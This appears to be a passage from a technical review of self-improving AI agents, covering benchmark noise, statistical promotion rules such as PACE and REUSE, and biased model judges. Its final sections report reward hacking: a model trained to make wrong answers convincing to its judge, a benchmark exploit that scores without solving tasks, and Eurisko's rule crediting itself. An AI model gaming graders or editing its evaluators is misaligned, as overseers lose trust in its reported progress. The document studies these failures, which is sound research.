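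The Huxley-Gödel Machine also separates making agents from testing them. The Darwin Gödel Machine gives every working child a batch of tests straight away. The Huxley-Gödel Machine instead runs one test at a time, on whichever agent looks promising, so a poor agent doesn't use up many tests. It allows a new agent only when the number of tests so far, raised to the power 0.6, is at least the number of agents. That permits about 16 agents after 100 tests and 55 after 800.

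Wang and colleagues prove that a system with perfect knowledge of every clade's potential could make the same decisions as a Gödel machine. They assume that proofs use none of the budget, that each self-modification uses one unit of it, that only the final agent matters and that tests are repeatable. These assumptions remove much of what made Schmidhuber's problem difficult, and the real system has only an estimate of each clade's potential. The theorem supports considering an agent's descendants when evaluating it, but does not guarantee that any particular edit is an improvement.

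The estimate predicted potential better than an agent's own score. On a 60-task subset of SWE-bench Verified, its correlation with the best result among an agent's descendants was 0.78 when agents with more tests counted for more, compared with 0.29 for the measure used by the Darwin Gödel Machine. When all agents counted equally, the gap was much smaller, 0.51 to 0.41. Wang and colleagues then gave the same starting agent and 800 test runs to three systems, including SICA, another coding agent that edits itself.

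| System | 60 SWE-bench tasks | CPU-hours | Polyglot | CPU-hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 40.0% | – | 20.3% | – |
| SICA | 50.0% | Stopped by errors | 25.4% | 572 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 53.3% | 1,231 | 27.1% | 2,385 |
| Huxley-Gödel Machine | 56.7% | 517 | 30.5% | 347 |

The Huxley-Gödel Machine uses much less computer time, partly because of its scheduling, which starts a new job whenever a processor is free. The difference in ability is less certain, because scores of 56.7% and 53.3% on 60 tasks differ by only two tasks, 34 solved versus 32.

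A longer run used all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified and 8,000 tests, and raised the score from 53.2% to 61.4%. Wang and colleagues tested the final agent on 207 tasks from a related benchmark, SWE-bench Lite, that had not been used to select it. It solved 40.1% of them, compared with 34.8% for its starting agent and 39.6% for SWE-agent, a leading human-designed system using the same model. The loop had produced a competitive agent, but that agent solved only one more task than SWE-agent.

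### Letting the improver edit itself

The Darwin Gödel Machine can't edit the procedure that turns its failures into instructions for the next change. People wrote that procedure for coding agents, and it relies on coding skill being useful for self-editing. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Hyperagents*, note that this would not work for an agent that writes poetry, since writing better poems would not make it better at changing its own code. They combined the part that does the tasks and the part that improves it into one program, called a hyperagent. The improving part can edit the whole program, including itself, and starts with a one-line instruction to modify any part of the code.

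The loop otherwise works much as before. It picks a parent from an archive, the parent edits itself, and the child is tested and joins the archive if it runs. The program cannot edit the language model, the tasks or the evaluator. In the main experiments, it also cannot edit the rule for choosing parents.

On Polyglot, the median score over five runs of 80 rounds rose from 14.0% to 34.0% on the selection tasks and from 8.4% to 26.7% on the full benchmark. This is about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine gained with instructions designed for coding. The editable improver mattered more on two other kinds of work, where Zhang and colleagues ran each system five times for 100 rounds. One was predicting whether a conference had accepted a research paper. The other was writing the reward that trains a simulated four-legged robot. The median scores on held-out tasks were:

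| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Starting agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand to these tasks | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagent with a frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagent | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The advantage over the hand-adapted system was not statistically significant, so the clearest benefit was that nobody had to do the adapting. The zeros for paper decisions also exaggerate the progress, because the starting agent's answers were in the wrong format and part of the later gain came from learning to give an answer that the evaluator could read. The robot result is stronger evidence. During the search, the reward had to make the robot walk forward, but the held-out task was to raise its body as high as possible. Hyperagents almost always wrote rewards that made it jump, while the hand-adapted system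 often wrote rewards that only made it stand tall.

Zhang and colleagues also moved the improvers to a new kind of work, grading solutions to olympiad mathematics problems. In the comparison that Chen and colleagues rejected, the task agent, which is the part that does the tasks, had moved along with the improver. A version of *Hyperagents* dated 3 November 2026 tests the two parts separately. Both improvers started with the original task agent and had 50 rounds, during which they could not change themselves. The original improver produced a median gain of 0.0, and the one from the earlier runs produced a gain of 0.620. Moving only the task agent produced a gain of 0.100.

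This swap test used five runs and held-out tasks, and it is good evidence that the improver got better at improving agents from that starting point. However, equal numbers of rounds may not have used the same resources. The starting agent again scored zero because of its output format, so an improver that could fix the format had an unusually large advantage. The advantage also faded when hyperagents could keep editing their improvers for 200 rounds. Those that started with the transferred improver reached 0.640, and those that started from scratch reached 0.610. The difference was not statistically significant, so the inherited skill seems mainly to have saved time.

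The edits suggest that it transferred because the improvers had added tools that are useful in almost any search, namely code to track scores across versions and a memory for their conclusions. In one note, an improver recorded that version 55 was the most accurate at judging papers but rejected too many, while version 64 was better balanced, and suggested combining them. Zhang and colleagues do not claim that their results establish self-accelerating improvement.

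### What an exact verifier buys

In all three systems, a higher score could mean that the new agent finds solutions more often, or that it can solve tasks that were impossible before. Chien-Ping Lu's experiment in *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* distinguishes the two cases by using programs small enough for a verifier to check completely.

Each program takes eight inputs, each either 0 or 1, and combines them in pairs until one output remains. This requires seven gates, each of which can be AND, OR or XOR. All seven start as AND. A repair agent, an ordinary search procedure without a neural network, has to change the gates until the program matches a hidden target. The verifier runs every proposal on all 256 possible input combinations. It either accepts the proposal or returns a combination on which the program is wrong, along with the correct output.

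Lu compared two ways of searching through the same list of candidates. A blind search submits them one after another. A search with feedback remembers every counterexample and skips any candidate that would get one of them wrong. Lu ran both on every solvable target in 16 different orders, first with permission to change only the four gates next to the inputs and then with permission to change all seven:

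| Gates the agent may change | Solvable targets | Mean checks, blind | Mean checks, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four | 81 | 41 | 5.56 |
| Seven | 2,187 | 1,094 | 10.42 |

With all seven gates open, feedback cut the mean number of checks from 1,094 to 10.42. This is roughly what we would expect if each counterexample ruled out half of the remaining candidates, since it would then take about 11 counterexamples to get from 2,187 candidates down to one. But the number of solvable targets stayed the same, because the searches with and without feedback always find the same first correct program.

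Permission to change more gates made new targets solvable. One such target outputs 1 if the first four inputs are all 1 or the last four are all 1. Under the old permissions, the final gate had to remain AND. On input 11110000, the last four inputs are all 0, and any mix of AND, OR and XOR gates outputs 0 when all its inputs are 0. The final AND therefore receives a 0 and outputs 0, but the target requires 1. No search procedure could solve this target under those permissions, whatever its feedback or budget. The wider permissions also nearly doubled the mean number of checks with feedback, so an agent with a small budget could gain new abilities and still score lower.

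By this distinction, the Darwin Gödel Machine's gains look mostly like better search. Its starting agent could already run commands and overwrite any file, so it could have submitted any solution the final agent did, but it found far fewer of them. The hyperagents' change of output format was closer to a new permission, because no answer could count until the evaluator could read it.

The savings depend on the verifier always being right. One false counterexample could make the search discard the correct program, which a search without that feedback would still have found. Exact verification also takes a lot of computation, because each additional input doubles the number of cases to check. A program with 64 inputs would need about 18 billion billion checks. Lu counted only calls to the verifier, but the search with feedback still had to examine candidates itself, so the saving in total computing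 work was smaller than the saving shown in the table.

### What was gained and lost

Self-rewriting systems became practical because developers stopped requiring proof that each change was an improvement. In most cases, they had no usable proof anyway. They can now accept a change to an agent's memory or tools without being able to explain why it helps a particular model. Proof can still work for narrow changes. For example, if a rewrite only makes a routine faster, developers may be able to prove that its outputs stay the same and then measure the speed.

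The main disadvantage of testing is that a benchmark measures only how a version performs now, whereas a Gödel machine's proof takes into account every later rewrite and all future reward. Testing a version's descendants gives some information about its long-term effects, but only after the system has spent resources producing them, and only on the same benchmark. Zhang, Hu and colleagues warn that a self-improvement loop could amplify faults that the benchmark doesn't measure. Proof would not remove this danger, because a Gödel machine's proof also leaves out anything that its designers didn't include in the utility function.

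Testing also needs a safeguard that is built into the proof-based approach. A Gödel machine can consider changing its own goal because it uses the old goal to judge whether the new one is better. The Darwin Gödel Machine and the hyperagents rely on people to prevent them from changing their evaluator. But Zhang, Yuan and Zhang describe a newer system, the Red Queen Gödel Machine, whose evaluators change along with its agents.

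A correct proof also stays correct no matter how many rewrites the searcher tried before finding it, but a top benchmark score becomes less reliable with more attempts. Among 80 equally good agents, one will score highest by luck, and a loop that selects by score will treat it as an improvement.

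## Noise, repeated testing and false improvements

An agent that takes the same test twice will often get two different scores, because its model chooses words partly at random and a small difference early in a task can change the rest of it. If a self-improvement loop keeps whichever version scores highest, its best score can therefore climb over many rounds even if none of the proposed changes improves the agent.

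### A loop in which nothing improves

Chen and colleagues calculate how far the scores would climb in a simple case. They write the development score of a version *c* as

*r*(*c*) = *u*(*c*) + *e*(*c*)

Here *u* is the version's true quality, its expected score on the kind of task the benchmark represents, and *e* is the error. The loop scores the starting system and then a series of proposals, and accepts a proposal whenever its score is higher than the current version's. Every proposal has the same true quality as the starting system, and the errors are independent draws from one distribution.

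The current version always has the highest score so far. The loop accepts the first proposal if it has the higher of two scores, which has a probability of 1/2. It accepts the second if it has the highest of three, which has a probability of 1/3, and so on. With 99 useless proposals, the expected number of acceptances is

1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/100 ≈ 4.2

The final version has the highest of 100 scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, that score is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The starting system's score is on average at the mean, so the expected false gain is 2.51 standard deviations. An audit on fresh tasks would show an average gain of zero.

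Suppose that the benchmark has 100 tasks and that every version has a 50% chance of solving each one. The standard deviation of the score is √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5 tasks, or 5 percentage points, so the false gain averages about 12.5 points. A typical run would start near 50% and finish near 62.5%. The false gain grows with the number of proposals, but slowly:

| Useless proposals | Expected acceptances | Expected false gain on 100 tasks |
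|---|---|---|
| 25 | 2.9 | 9.9 points |
| 99 | 4.2 | 12.5 points |
| 1,000 | 6.5 | 16.2 points |

About half of the 4.2 acceptances come in the first ten proposals, so the scores look as if the loop found the easy improvements first and then ran into diminishing returns.

AIDE² accepted seven of its 99 proposals. A loop whose proposals were all useless would still accept seven or more in about one run in nine, so the count is weak evidence of improvement without the results on outside benchmarks.

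The assumption that errors are independent is unrealistic, because all versions usually attempt the same tasks. If those tasks happen to be easy, every score rises together and no version gains an advantage. If the errors of any two versions have a correlation of *ρ*, the shared part cancels and the false gain is multiplied by √(1 − *ρ*), so a correlation of 0.5 would reduce 12.5 points to about 8.9. The expected number of acceptances would still be 4.2, because the unshared part of the error still decides which version scores highest. The loop would accept nothing only if the errors were perfectly correlated, because every score would then tie.

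Other features of real loops can reduce or increase false gains. A loop that requires a minimum margin of improvement accepts fewer useless changes. But an edited copy of a lucky version may inherit whatever suited that version to these particular tasks, so later proposals can start with an advantage. Chen and colleagues therefore treat their result as a reference point, not a limit on the size of false gains.

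### False gains in practice

In *PACE*, ZayxShawn (2026) tested loops like this with small language models, mainly on school mathematics. In each round, another model proposed an edit to the agent's instructions, and the loop kept the edit if it raised the agent's score on a fixed set of 40 problems. ZayxShawn then checked each accepted edit on 120 other problems. When no real gain was available, the loop accepted between 13 and 21 edits per run, and 72% to 100% of them did not improve the score on the other problems.

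A loop can accept many false improvements if it rescores the current version in each round. The current version then no longer keeps its earlier lucky score, so an equally good proposal wins almost half the time. False improvements can also make the system worse, because many proposals in practice are worse than the current version and can be accepted with a little luck. The weakest agent lost 4.9 points of accuracy over its run.

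One way to measure false gains is to run a loop with shuffled feedback, so that it has nothing to learn from. Another is to evaluate an unchanged system as if it were a new version. Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) did this in *Phantom Gains* by giving Qwen3-8B, a small open model, the same 200 mathematics problems twice. With no training between the passes, the model got 6 problems right only on the second pass and 9 only on the first. They had set it to always choose its most likely next word, which should have made its answers repeatable, but servers process requests in batches, which slightly changes the arithmetic. In a further test, sending the requests one at a time cut the number of changed verdicts from 16 to 4.

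Noise also makes it hard to tell whether a system can solve problems that were previously out of reach. One common measure counts a problem as newly solvable if the old model failed on every attempt and the new one succeeded at least once. With 128 attempts per problem, the untrained model "gained" 7 of the 25 competition problems that it had failed to solve in an earlier evaluation. It solved each of the seven only once, by luck, so requiring two successes removed them all. However, over 110 comparisons between evaluations of the same untrained model, the stricter rule still had a false rate of 5.8%, so one comparison is not enough to measure the noise.

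Xu and colleagues then pooled 1,408 attempts per problem to get a more reliable baseline. Of the 22 problems that the original model rarely or never solved, three forms of self-training improved results on 0 to 2, while training on a stronger model's solutions improved results on 8 to 11. This suggests that self-training added little on the hardest problems, though the evidence comes from one small model and a few competition problems.

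### How many runs it takes to detect a small gain

Suppose that a new version really is 2 points better, solving 52% of tasks instead of 50%. To detect this, developers have to choose how often they are willing to be wrong. A common choice is 5% significance, which means a 5% chance of reporting a difference when there is none, and 80% power, which means an 80% chance of detecting a difference that is real. If every run is independent, the number of task runs for each version is

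*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*<sub>1</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>1</sub>) + *p*<sub>2</sub>(1 − *p*<sub>2</sub>)] / *δ*²

where *p*<sub>1</sub> and *p*<sub>2</sub> are the two success rates and *δ* is the difference between them. The numbers 1.96 and 0.84 come from the chosen significance and power. With a difference of 0.02, this gives about 9,800 runs per version. A 1-point gain would take four times as many, while a 10-point gain would take just under 400.

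Most loops use far fewer runs than this to test a proposal. Fu, Kulanthaivelu and Yamada (2026), in *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search*, report that testing an agent on 50 programming tasks cost about $6. At that rate, 9,800 runs would cost almost $1,200 for each version. Running the same 100 tasks 98 times would measure performance on those tasks very precisely, but the agent's performance on other tasks would remain uncertain.

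Paired tests need fewer runs. Both versions attempt the same tasks, and the comparison uses only those that exactly one of them solves. If *d* is the share of such tasks, the test needs roughly 7.85 × *d* / *δ*² tasks in total. Two unrelated agents that each solve half of the tasks would get different results on 50% of them, which gives 9,800 again. But a new version is usually similar to the old one, and if their results differ on only 10% of tasks, detecting a 2-point gain takes just under 2,000. Randomness limits this reduction, because even an unchanged agent will solve some tasks on one run and fail them on another.

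The coding agent's rise from 62 solved tasks to 67 could be weak evidence of improvement. Suppose the new version solved 10 tasks that the old one failed, and failed 5 that the old one solved. If the two versions were equally good, each of these 15 differences would be like a coin toss, and the chance of 10 or more favoring the new version would be 15%. If the new version had instead solved five tasks that the old one failed, and failed none that the old one solved, its score would have risen by the same amount, but the chance of all five differences favoring it would be only 3%.

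PACE, the rule ZayxShawn proposes, turns this comparison into a series of bets. The stake starts at 1, and each bet puts half of the current stake on the new version winning the next disagreement. A win multiplies the stake by 1.5 and a loss halves it. The loop accepts the new version if the stake reaches 20, which takes at least eight wins. If the new version is no better, the bets are at best fair and the chance of ever reaching 20 is at most 5%, so the test can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

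In another experiment, ZayxShawn planted one harmful instruction that the loop could remove. In five runs with each of two models, PACE removed it and accepted no other edits. The ordinary rule accepted 3 to 3.4 edits per run, of which 30% to 42% were false improvements. A stricter test can also miss real gains. When removing the instruction was worth only 18 points, PACE gained 14 and the ordinary rule gained all 18.

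### Why a benchmark wears out

The 5% limit in PACE applies to each proposal, so a hundred useless proposals could still produce about five false acceptances. One standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of planned tests. The correction works for tests that developers could have listed in advance, but a self-improvement loop uses the results of earlier tests to decide what to try next.

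Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, separate three ways in which luck can lead to a false promotion:

- The loop may pick the best of several candidates in one round.
- It may run tests over many rounds.
- It may design later candidates using results from the same tasks on which it will test them.

Fresh tasks in every round would remove only the last of these, adaptive reuse, which can be much worse than simple repetition. For example, 25 small changes might make no difference on average but each happen to raise the score on the same benchmark by one standard deviation. If their effects add up, combining them raises the score by 25 of those units. Combining 25 changes chosen without regard to their scores would typically move it by only 5, because most of the effects would cancel. The first combination therefore looks better by five times this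 typical variation, which would count as overwhelming evidence in a statistical test, yet it is no better on new tasks.

An improver could find these changes without seeing any scores, by noting which ones the loop accepted. Sun and colleagues use a similar construction to prove that, for a broad class of promotion rules, the loop must require stronger evidence as it accepts more changes. Otherwise, some improver will eventually get a useless change accepted.

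Held-out tasks provide a fair audit the first time, but if developers use the result to choose between versions, the tasks become part of the selection process and no longer provide an independent check. Larger test sets delay this problem, since quadrupling the number of tasks halves the noise. New tasks solve it, but writing and checking them can be slow for the long tasks that agents do.

Repeated testing often causes less overfitting, meaning less adaptation to the particular test data, than worst-case theory predicts. Chen and colleagues cite studies that found this on ImageNet, a widely reused image-recognition benchmark, and on Kaggle, a site that hosts machine learning competitions. One likely reason is that competing systems make many of the same mistakes. The worst case also requires someone to combine lucky changes systematically, which few people do. But an automated loop could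 do this by accident, since it keeps whatever raises the score and builds on it.

### REUSE

Sun and colleagues propose a promotion rule called REUSE, which lets a loop use the same evaluation tasks many times while limiting the chance of any false promotion. In each round:

1. The improver proposes up to *K* candidates, using separate development data and the loop's past decisions.
2. Each candidate and the current version attempt the same evaluation tasks.
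3. A candidate passes if its wins over the current version would be sufficiently unlikely between two equally good systems. This is the coin-toss calculation used above for the coding agent.
4. If several candidates pass, the loop promotes the one with the largest measured gain. The improver learns only which candidate won, if any, and never sees a score.

The last step makes the guarantee possible. If there is one candidate per round, each decision has two possible outcomes, so ten rounds have at most 1,024 possible histories. Detailed scores would create far more. Given the development data and the improver's random choices, each history determines what the improver would propose next. Someone could therefore, in principle, list every possible comparison before looking at the evaluation tasks. REUSE spreads its permitted error over this list.

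Let *α* be the permitted chance of an error in the whole run. In round *t*, after *p* promotions, each comparison gets

*δ* = *α* / [*t*(*t* + 1) × (*p* + 1)(*p* + 2) × C(*t* − 1, *p*) × *K*<sup>*p* + 1</sup>]

C(*t* − 1, *p*) is the number of ways to choose which earlier rounds had promotions. The powers of *K* count the possible winners in those rounds and the candidates in the current one. The other terms divide the error over rounds and numbers of promotions so that the total never exceeds *α*, however long the run lasts. REUSE uses half of *δ* for the test and half for a lower bound on the size of each gain. By adding these bounds, it also certifies a minimum total improvement.

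With *α* = 0.05 and one candidate per round, *δ* is 0.0125 in the first round. A candidate that lost no disagreements would need eight wins to pass. In the tenth round, after three promotions, such a candidate would need 23.

REUSE guarantees, with a probability of at least 95%, that every promotion in the run is a real improvement. This assumes that the evaluation tasks are a random sample that played no part in development, and that they influence the search only through the promotion decisions. A "real" improvement means better average performance on that kind of task, as judged by the scorer used, so REUSE can't correct a scorer that consistently favours wrong answers. *Verification and Self-Improvement in Agentic AI* describes a related guarantee for fresh paired tests and adds an allowance for differences between the evaluation and real use.

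The smallest gain that REUSE can reliably detect is approximately

√(2*d* × ln(2/*δ*) / *n*)

where *n* is the number of evaluation tasks and *d* is again the share on which the two versions disagree. With 2,000 tasks and 10% disagreement, this is about 2.3 points in the first round and 4.0 points in the tenth round after three promotions. With only 100 tasks, the two versions would disagree on about ten, and the candidate would have to win all of them even in the first round. The method therefore suits large sets of cheap tasks much better than the small sets of long tasks on which developers often test agents.

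Sun and colleagues tested REUSE on a problem of the first kind. A small language model proposed changes to a program that predicts the type of forest on a piece of land from data such as elevation and soil. Each run had 200 rounds with up to eight candidates, and the researchers estimated true gains on 50,000 examples that no loop could use. These are the totals for 30 runs with 2,000 evaluation examples:

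| Promotion rule | False promotions | Mean true gain |
|---|---|---|
| Highest score wins | 75 of 390 (19.2%) | 7.04 points |
| Highest score wins, parents drawn from the top four | 89 of 429 (20.7%) | 6.72 points |
| Highest score wins, parents chosen as in the Darwin Gödel Machine | 34 of 193 (17.6%) | 3.89 points |
| Paired test at 5% for each candidate, similar to PACE | 4 of 193 (2.1%) | 6.45 points |
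| Bonferroni correction for 1,600 tests | 0 of 38 | 2.35 points |
| REUSE | 0 of 97 | 7.02 points |

REUSE reduced the share of false promotions from as much as 20.7% to zero, and it also made none with 10,000 evaluation examples. But the simplest rule, which promotes the highest score, produced an equally good final system. That rule's development score overstated the final gain by only 0.43 points, which fits the mild overfitting on ImageNet and Kaggle. The benefit of REUSE in this experiment was that developers could trust each step. The minimum gain it certified was also very cautious, averaging 0.74 points in a separate set of ten runs when the true gain was 6.38.

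Much of the success came from screening. The improver first worked on 20,000 development examples, and a candidate had to clearly beat the current version on those before it was tested on the evaluation set. The ten runs averaged 4.3 uses of the evaluation set per run, so the evidence required to promote a change stayed fairly low. When Sun and colleagues instead tested a candidate on the evaluation set in every round, REUSE still made no false promotions, but it promoted only one change per run, slightly fewer than the Bonferroni rule did.

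The final test mattered when screening was poor. With only 500 development examples and a lower bar for submission, REUSE rejected all nine candidates that were not improvements and accepted 47 that were. A version that skipped the test made six false promotions in ten runs.

### Cheap judgements before full tests

Fu and colleagues address the cost of testing with SIFT, a system that asks a model judge to compare agents before they take the full test. It is built on the code of the Darwin Gödel Machine and works as follows:

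1. A model edits the code of an existing agent to produce a child.
2. The child attempts a few tasks, which removes versions that don't work.
3. The judge reads the complete code of the child and of one existing agent, and picks the one it expects to perform better. It repeats this for up to ten of the strongest agents. It sees no tasks or test results.
4. SIFT combines all the judgements into a ranking.
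5. The child joins a queue for a test on 50 tasks, with the most promising agents first. Meanwhile, SIFT can already use the child as a parent.

The ranking uses the Bradley–Terry model, which gives each agent *i* a strength *θ<sub>i</sub>* and assumes that

probability that the judge prefers *i* to *j* = *θ<sub>i</sub>* / (*θ<sub>i</sub>* + *θ<sub>j</sub>*)

An agent with strength 3 should therefore win 75% of its comparisons with an agent of strength 1. SIFT finds the strengths that best fit all the wins and losses, so a few inconsistent judgements do little harm. When it chooses the next parent, it favours agents that rank high on strength, have a high test score and have rarely been used as a parent.

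Ten comparisons cost about $0.44 and take about 2.5 minutes of processor time, while a test on 50 tasks costs $6 and takes 2.6 hours. On Polyglot, SIFT produced an agent that solved 31.1% of tasks after 224 CPU-hours. The Huxley-Gödel Machine had reached 30.5% with the same coding model after 347 CPU-hours. The scores differ by only about one task in 225, and the final test included the 50 tasks used in the search, so the saving in processor time is the clearer result.

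A second experiment, on a benchmark of command-line tasks, produced what looks like a false gain. The starting agent solved 14 of the 50 search tasks. After a search without a judge, the top-scoring agent solved 19, a rise of 10 points. Fu and colleagues then ran the selected agents three times on the full benchmark of 89 tasks:

| Agent | Search score | Mean score on the full benchmark |
|---|---|---|
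| Starting agent | 14 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, search without a judge | 19 of 50 | 26.0 of 89 |
| Highest score, search with a judge | 19 of 50 | 25.0 of 89 |
| Judge's first choice | 18 of 50 | 32.7 of 89 |

Neither of the agents with the top search score was better than the starting agent. Luck could easily explain their apparent progress, because the null-loop calculation gives an expected false gain of about 13 points for 30 useless proposals on a test this small. Stricter time limits during the search may also have contributed.

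In the search with a judge, the judge's first choice had a slightly lower search score than the top-scoring agent but was clearly better on the full benchmark. This was because the top-scoring agent's main addition, a tool for checking its own work, was switched off by default, which the judge could tell from the code alone. The judge's mistakes have different causes from lucky test results, so an agent that does well with both the judge and the tests is more likely to be a real improvement.

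SIFT offers no guarantee like that of REUSE, and its results depend on the judge. The judges in its best runs were stronger models than the ones doing the coding, so part of the progress came from outside the system being improved. On the command-line tasks, a weaker judge's ranking of the 20 fully tested agents correlated with their true order almost as well as the stronger judge's (0.71 compared with 0.72). But the weaker judge ordered only half of the pairs in its own top five correctly, which is no better than chance.

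## Judges that err and systems that exploit them

Running more tests reduces random error, but it can't correct a judge that makes the same mistake every time. A model judge that overrates long answers will do so on 10,000 tasks just as it does on 100. Such a bias does more damage in a self-improvement loop than in an ordinary evaluation, because the loop searches for whatever the judge scores highly, including answers it overrates.

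### Four kinds of feedback

In a survey of 1,250 papers published between 2024 and 2026, Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), in *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, ranked the signals that improvement loops use, from the most reliable to the least:

1. Formal verifiers, such as proof checkers, let a loop run indefinitely without accepting a false proof.
2. Execution results come from running something, usually a program's tests or a benchmark. They are reliable but incomplete.
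3. Model judges can assess almost anything, including essays and research plans. A judge can't reliably assess work that is beyond its own competence, and a system can learn to please it.
4. A system's own assessment, such as its confidence in an answer, costs almost nothing and is the easiest signal to game. A loop that rewards confidence reinforces the mistakes the model is most sure of.

The weaker signals cover more kinds of work, which is why developers use them at all.

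The survey found that demonstrated self-improvement follows this order. Two of the clearest successes, FunSearch and AlphaEvolve, rely on the top two levels. FunSearch found new mathematical constructions, and AlphaEvolve, a coding agent from Google, found faster methods that the company now uses in its AI infrastructure. At the bottom of the order, language models without outside feedback mostly fail to correct their own reasoning, and trying can make their answers worse. In one experiment, models from three companies criticised and revised their own work for ten rounds. The amount of new information in each revision fell by 55% as the models increasingly just reworded their work. After a single outside check in the third round, they made progress again.

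Chen, Wang and Qu call this a qualitative pattern observed across the papers, not a measured law. One person classified the papers, largely with keyword rules. A strong verifier makes improvement easier to demonstrate as well as to achieve, so part of the pattern may reflect what researchers were able to show.

Even the second level is less reliable than it looks. *Veritas* (Zhang, Bai and colleagues, 2026) reports that 93 developers reviewed 1,699 tasks from SWE-bench, the source of the coding benchmark used for the Darwin Gödel Machine. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks because the tests could reject valid solutions, and in all, 68.3% were unusable. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 tasks from the remainder, yet a later audit found that 26 of these had tests that accepted wrong solutions. Another group built an exploit that solved no tasks but scored 100% on SWE-bench Verified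 and two other benchmarks.

Veritas gets a coding agent to write verifiers for tasks that have none. Zhang, Bai and colleagues compared its verdicts with those of official verifiers, using a measure that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Veritas scored 0.79 on customer-service tasks and 0.47 on command-line tasks, both higher than any of the seven other harnesses they tried with the same underlying model. Generated verifiers mostly erred by rejecting correct solutions. That is the safer kind of error for a self-improvement loop, although a verifier that keeps rejecting unusual solutions will steer the loop towards conventional ones.

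### When an audit shares the judge's bias

Held-out tasks don't protect an audit if its grader makes the same mistakes as the judge inside the loop. Chen, Zhu and Zheng, who calculated the false gains from random error, also worked out the size of this effect. They split the error in a version's development score into a systematic bias *b* and random noise *ε*:

*e*(*c*) = *b*(*c*) + *ε*(*c*)

The audit has an error of its own, *λb*(*c*) + *ξ*(*c*), where *ξ* is noise and *λ* is the share of the bias that the audit's grader has in common with the development judge. If the two graders' errors are unrelated, *λ* is 0. If the audit uses the same judge in the same way, *λ* is 1. As long as the audit's noise averages out to zero,

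expected audited gain − expected true gain = *λ* × E[*b*(final system) − *b*(initial system)]

Suppose the audit shares half of the bias, and the loop accepts ten changes that each add 2 points of bias. The bias rises by 20 points, so the audit overstates the gain by 10. If the true gain is 3 points, the development score rises by about 23 and the audit score by about 13. The audit looks effective because it removes 10 points of false progress, but about 10 of the remaining 13 points are also false. Auditing ten times as many tasks would reduce the margin of error around the 13 but wouldn't remove the bias.

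To estimate *λ*, developers need a reference whose errors are unrelated to the judge's bias, such as an executable check, a panel of experts whose agreement is known, or a set of examples with trusted labels. Open-ended work often has none of these. A judge from another company is not enough, because different models can share a bias.

### More convincing wrong answers

Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, tested what happens when a model trains on its own verdicts. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, answered school mathematics problems and then judged its answers without seeing the correct ones. Zhou trained it to prefer the answers it had accepted over those it had rejected. Zhou also checked the final answers against the known solutions, but kept the results hidden from the model and out of the training. The model's extended reasoning was switched off, which kept its accuracy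 low.

The share of answers that the judge accepted rose from 72% to 94%, while the hidden accuracy stayed at about 20%. The model had learned to make its wrong answers more convincing. The wrong answers that the judge accepted after training were shorter on average, with a clean structure and bad arithmetic. In a control run, Zhou rewarded correct answers instead of accepted ones. The judge's verdicts did not become inflated, and accuracy rose by about 3 points, so the problem came from rewarding the judge's approval rather than from the training method.

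The gap between the acceptance rate and accuracy can't be larger than the share of answers that are wrong. At 20% accuracy it can reach 80 percentage points, and Zhou measured 73.5. When the model could reason at length, it got about 84% of the answers right before training, and the gap was only 8.6 points. The gap can therefore be largest in systems working near the limit of their ability, where most attempts fail.

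Zhou then asked other judges to grade the same answers. Since accuracy hardly changed, a judge that accepted more wrong answers after the training had picked up some of the false gain. Dividing each judge's increase by the increase for the model's own judge gives a rough estimate of *λ*:

| Judge | Wrong answers accepted before training | After training | Rough *λ* |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same model | 65.1% | 90.6% | 1 |
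| Larger model from the same family (Qwen3-14B) | 56.9% | 76.6% | 0.77 |
| Google's Gemma-3-12B | 76.4% | 91.8% | 0.60 |
| Meta's Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0% | 56.8% | 0.35 |
| Three families, all of which must accept | 43.8% | 55.2% | 0.45 |
| The same model, solving the problem without seeing the answer | 1.2% | 1.0% | 0 |

Judges from other families shared much of the bias, even though nobody had trained the model to fool them. Training against all three families at once taught the model to satisfy all of them, and a larger judge not used in the training accepted 85% of its wrong answers, up from 56%.

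The model could solve 93% of these problems when it reasoned at length, but seeing a proposed answer misled it. Telling it to recompute the answer before judging helped only a little, and it still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers. When it had to write down its own answer before comparing the two, it accepted only 1.2%, even with the proposed answer in view (last row of the table). A judge that does this accepts a wrong answer only if it independently makes the same mistake, so its false acceptance rate can't exceed its own error rate.

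Zhou also used the blind solver's verdicts as the training reward. The solver accepted none of about 380 wrong answers, which prevented false progress, but accuracy stayed flat. The remedy also requires a judge that can solve the task. On programming problems, committing to an answer first helped the larger judges but made the smallest one worse, because most of its own solutions were wrong. Finally, the remedy requires an answer that a program can compare exactly, and a research report has no single answer.

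A loop that only selects among candidates, without any training, has the same problem. Zhou had a small model write 16 programs for each of 120 problems, then act as judge and choose one. With one program per problem, the judge's acceptance rate was 20 points above the rate at which the programs passed hidden tests. With 16 to choose from, the gap grew to 59 points, while the pass rate rose only from 27% to 29%.

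### Reward hacking

Zhou's model raised its score without doing better work, which is a form of reward hacking. This doesn't require any intention to deceive. If version A solves 60 of 100 tasks, while version B solves 50 and passes another 20 by cheating, a loop that counts passes will keep B. In a system that edits itself, B then also makes the next round of changes.

An early example is Eurisko, a 1980s program that revised its own rules of thumb. The program rated each rule by how much the rule had contributed to valuable discoveries. Douglas Lenat, who wrote Eurisko, noticed that one new rule had almost the highest possible rating, and found that it had simply been crediting itself with other rules' discoveries. Because the rules could change the program's code, they could also have changed most safeguards, so Lenat prevented them from changing a small part of the code.

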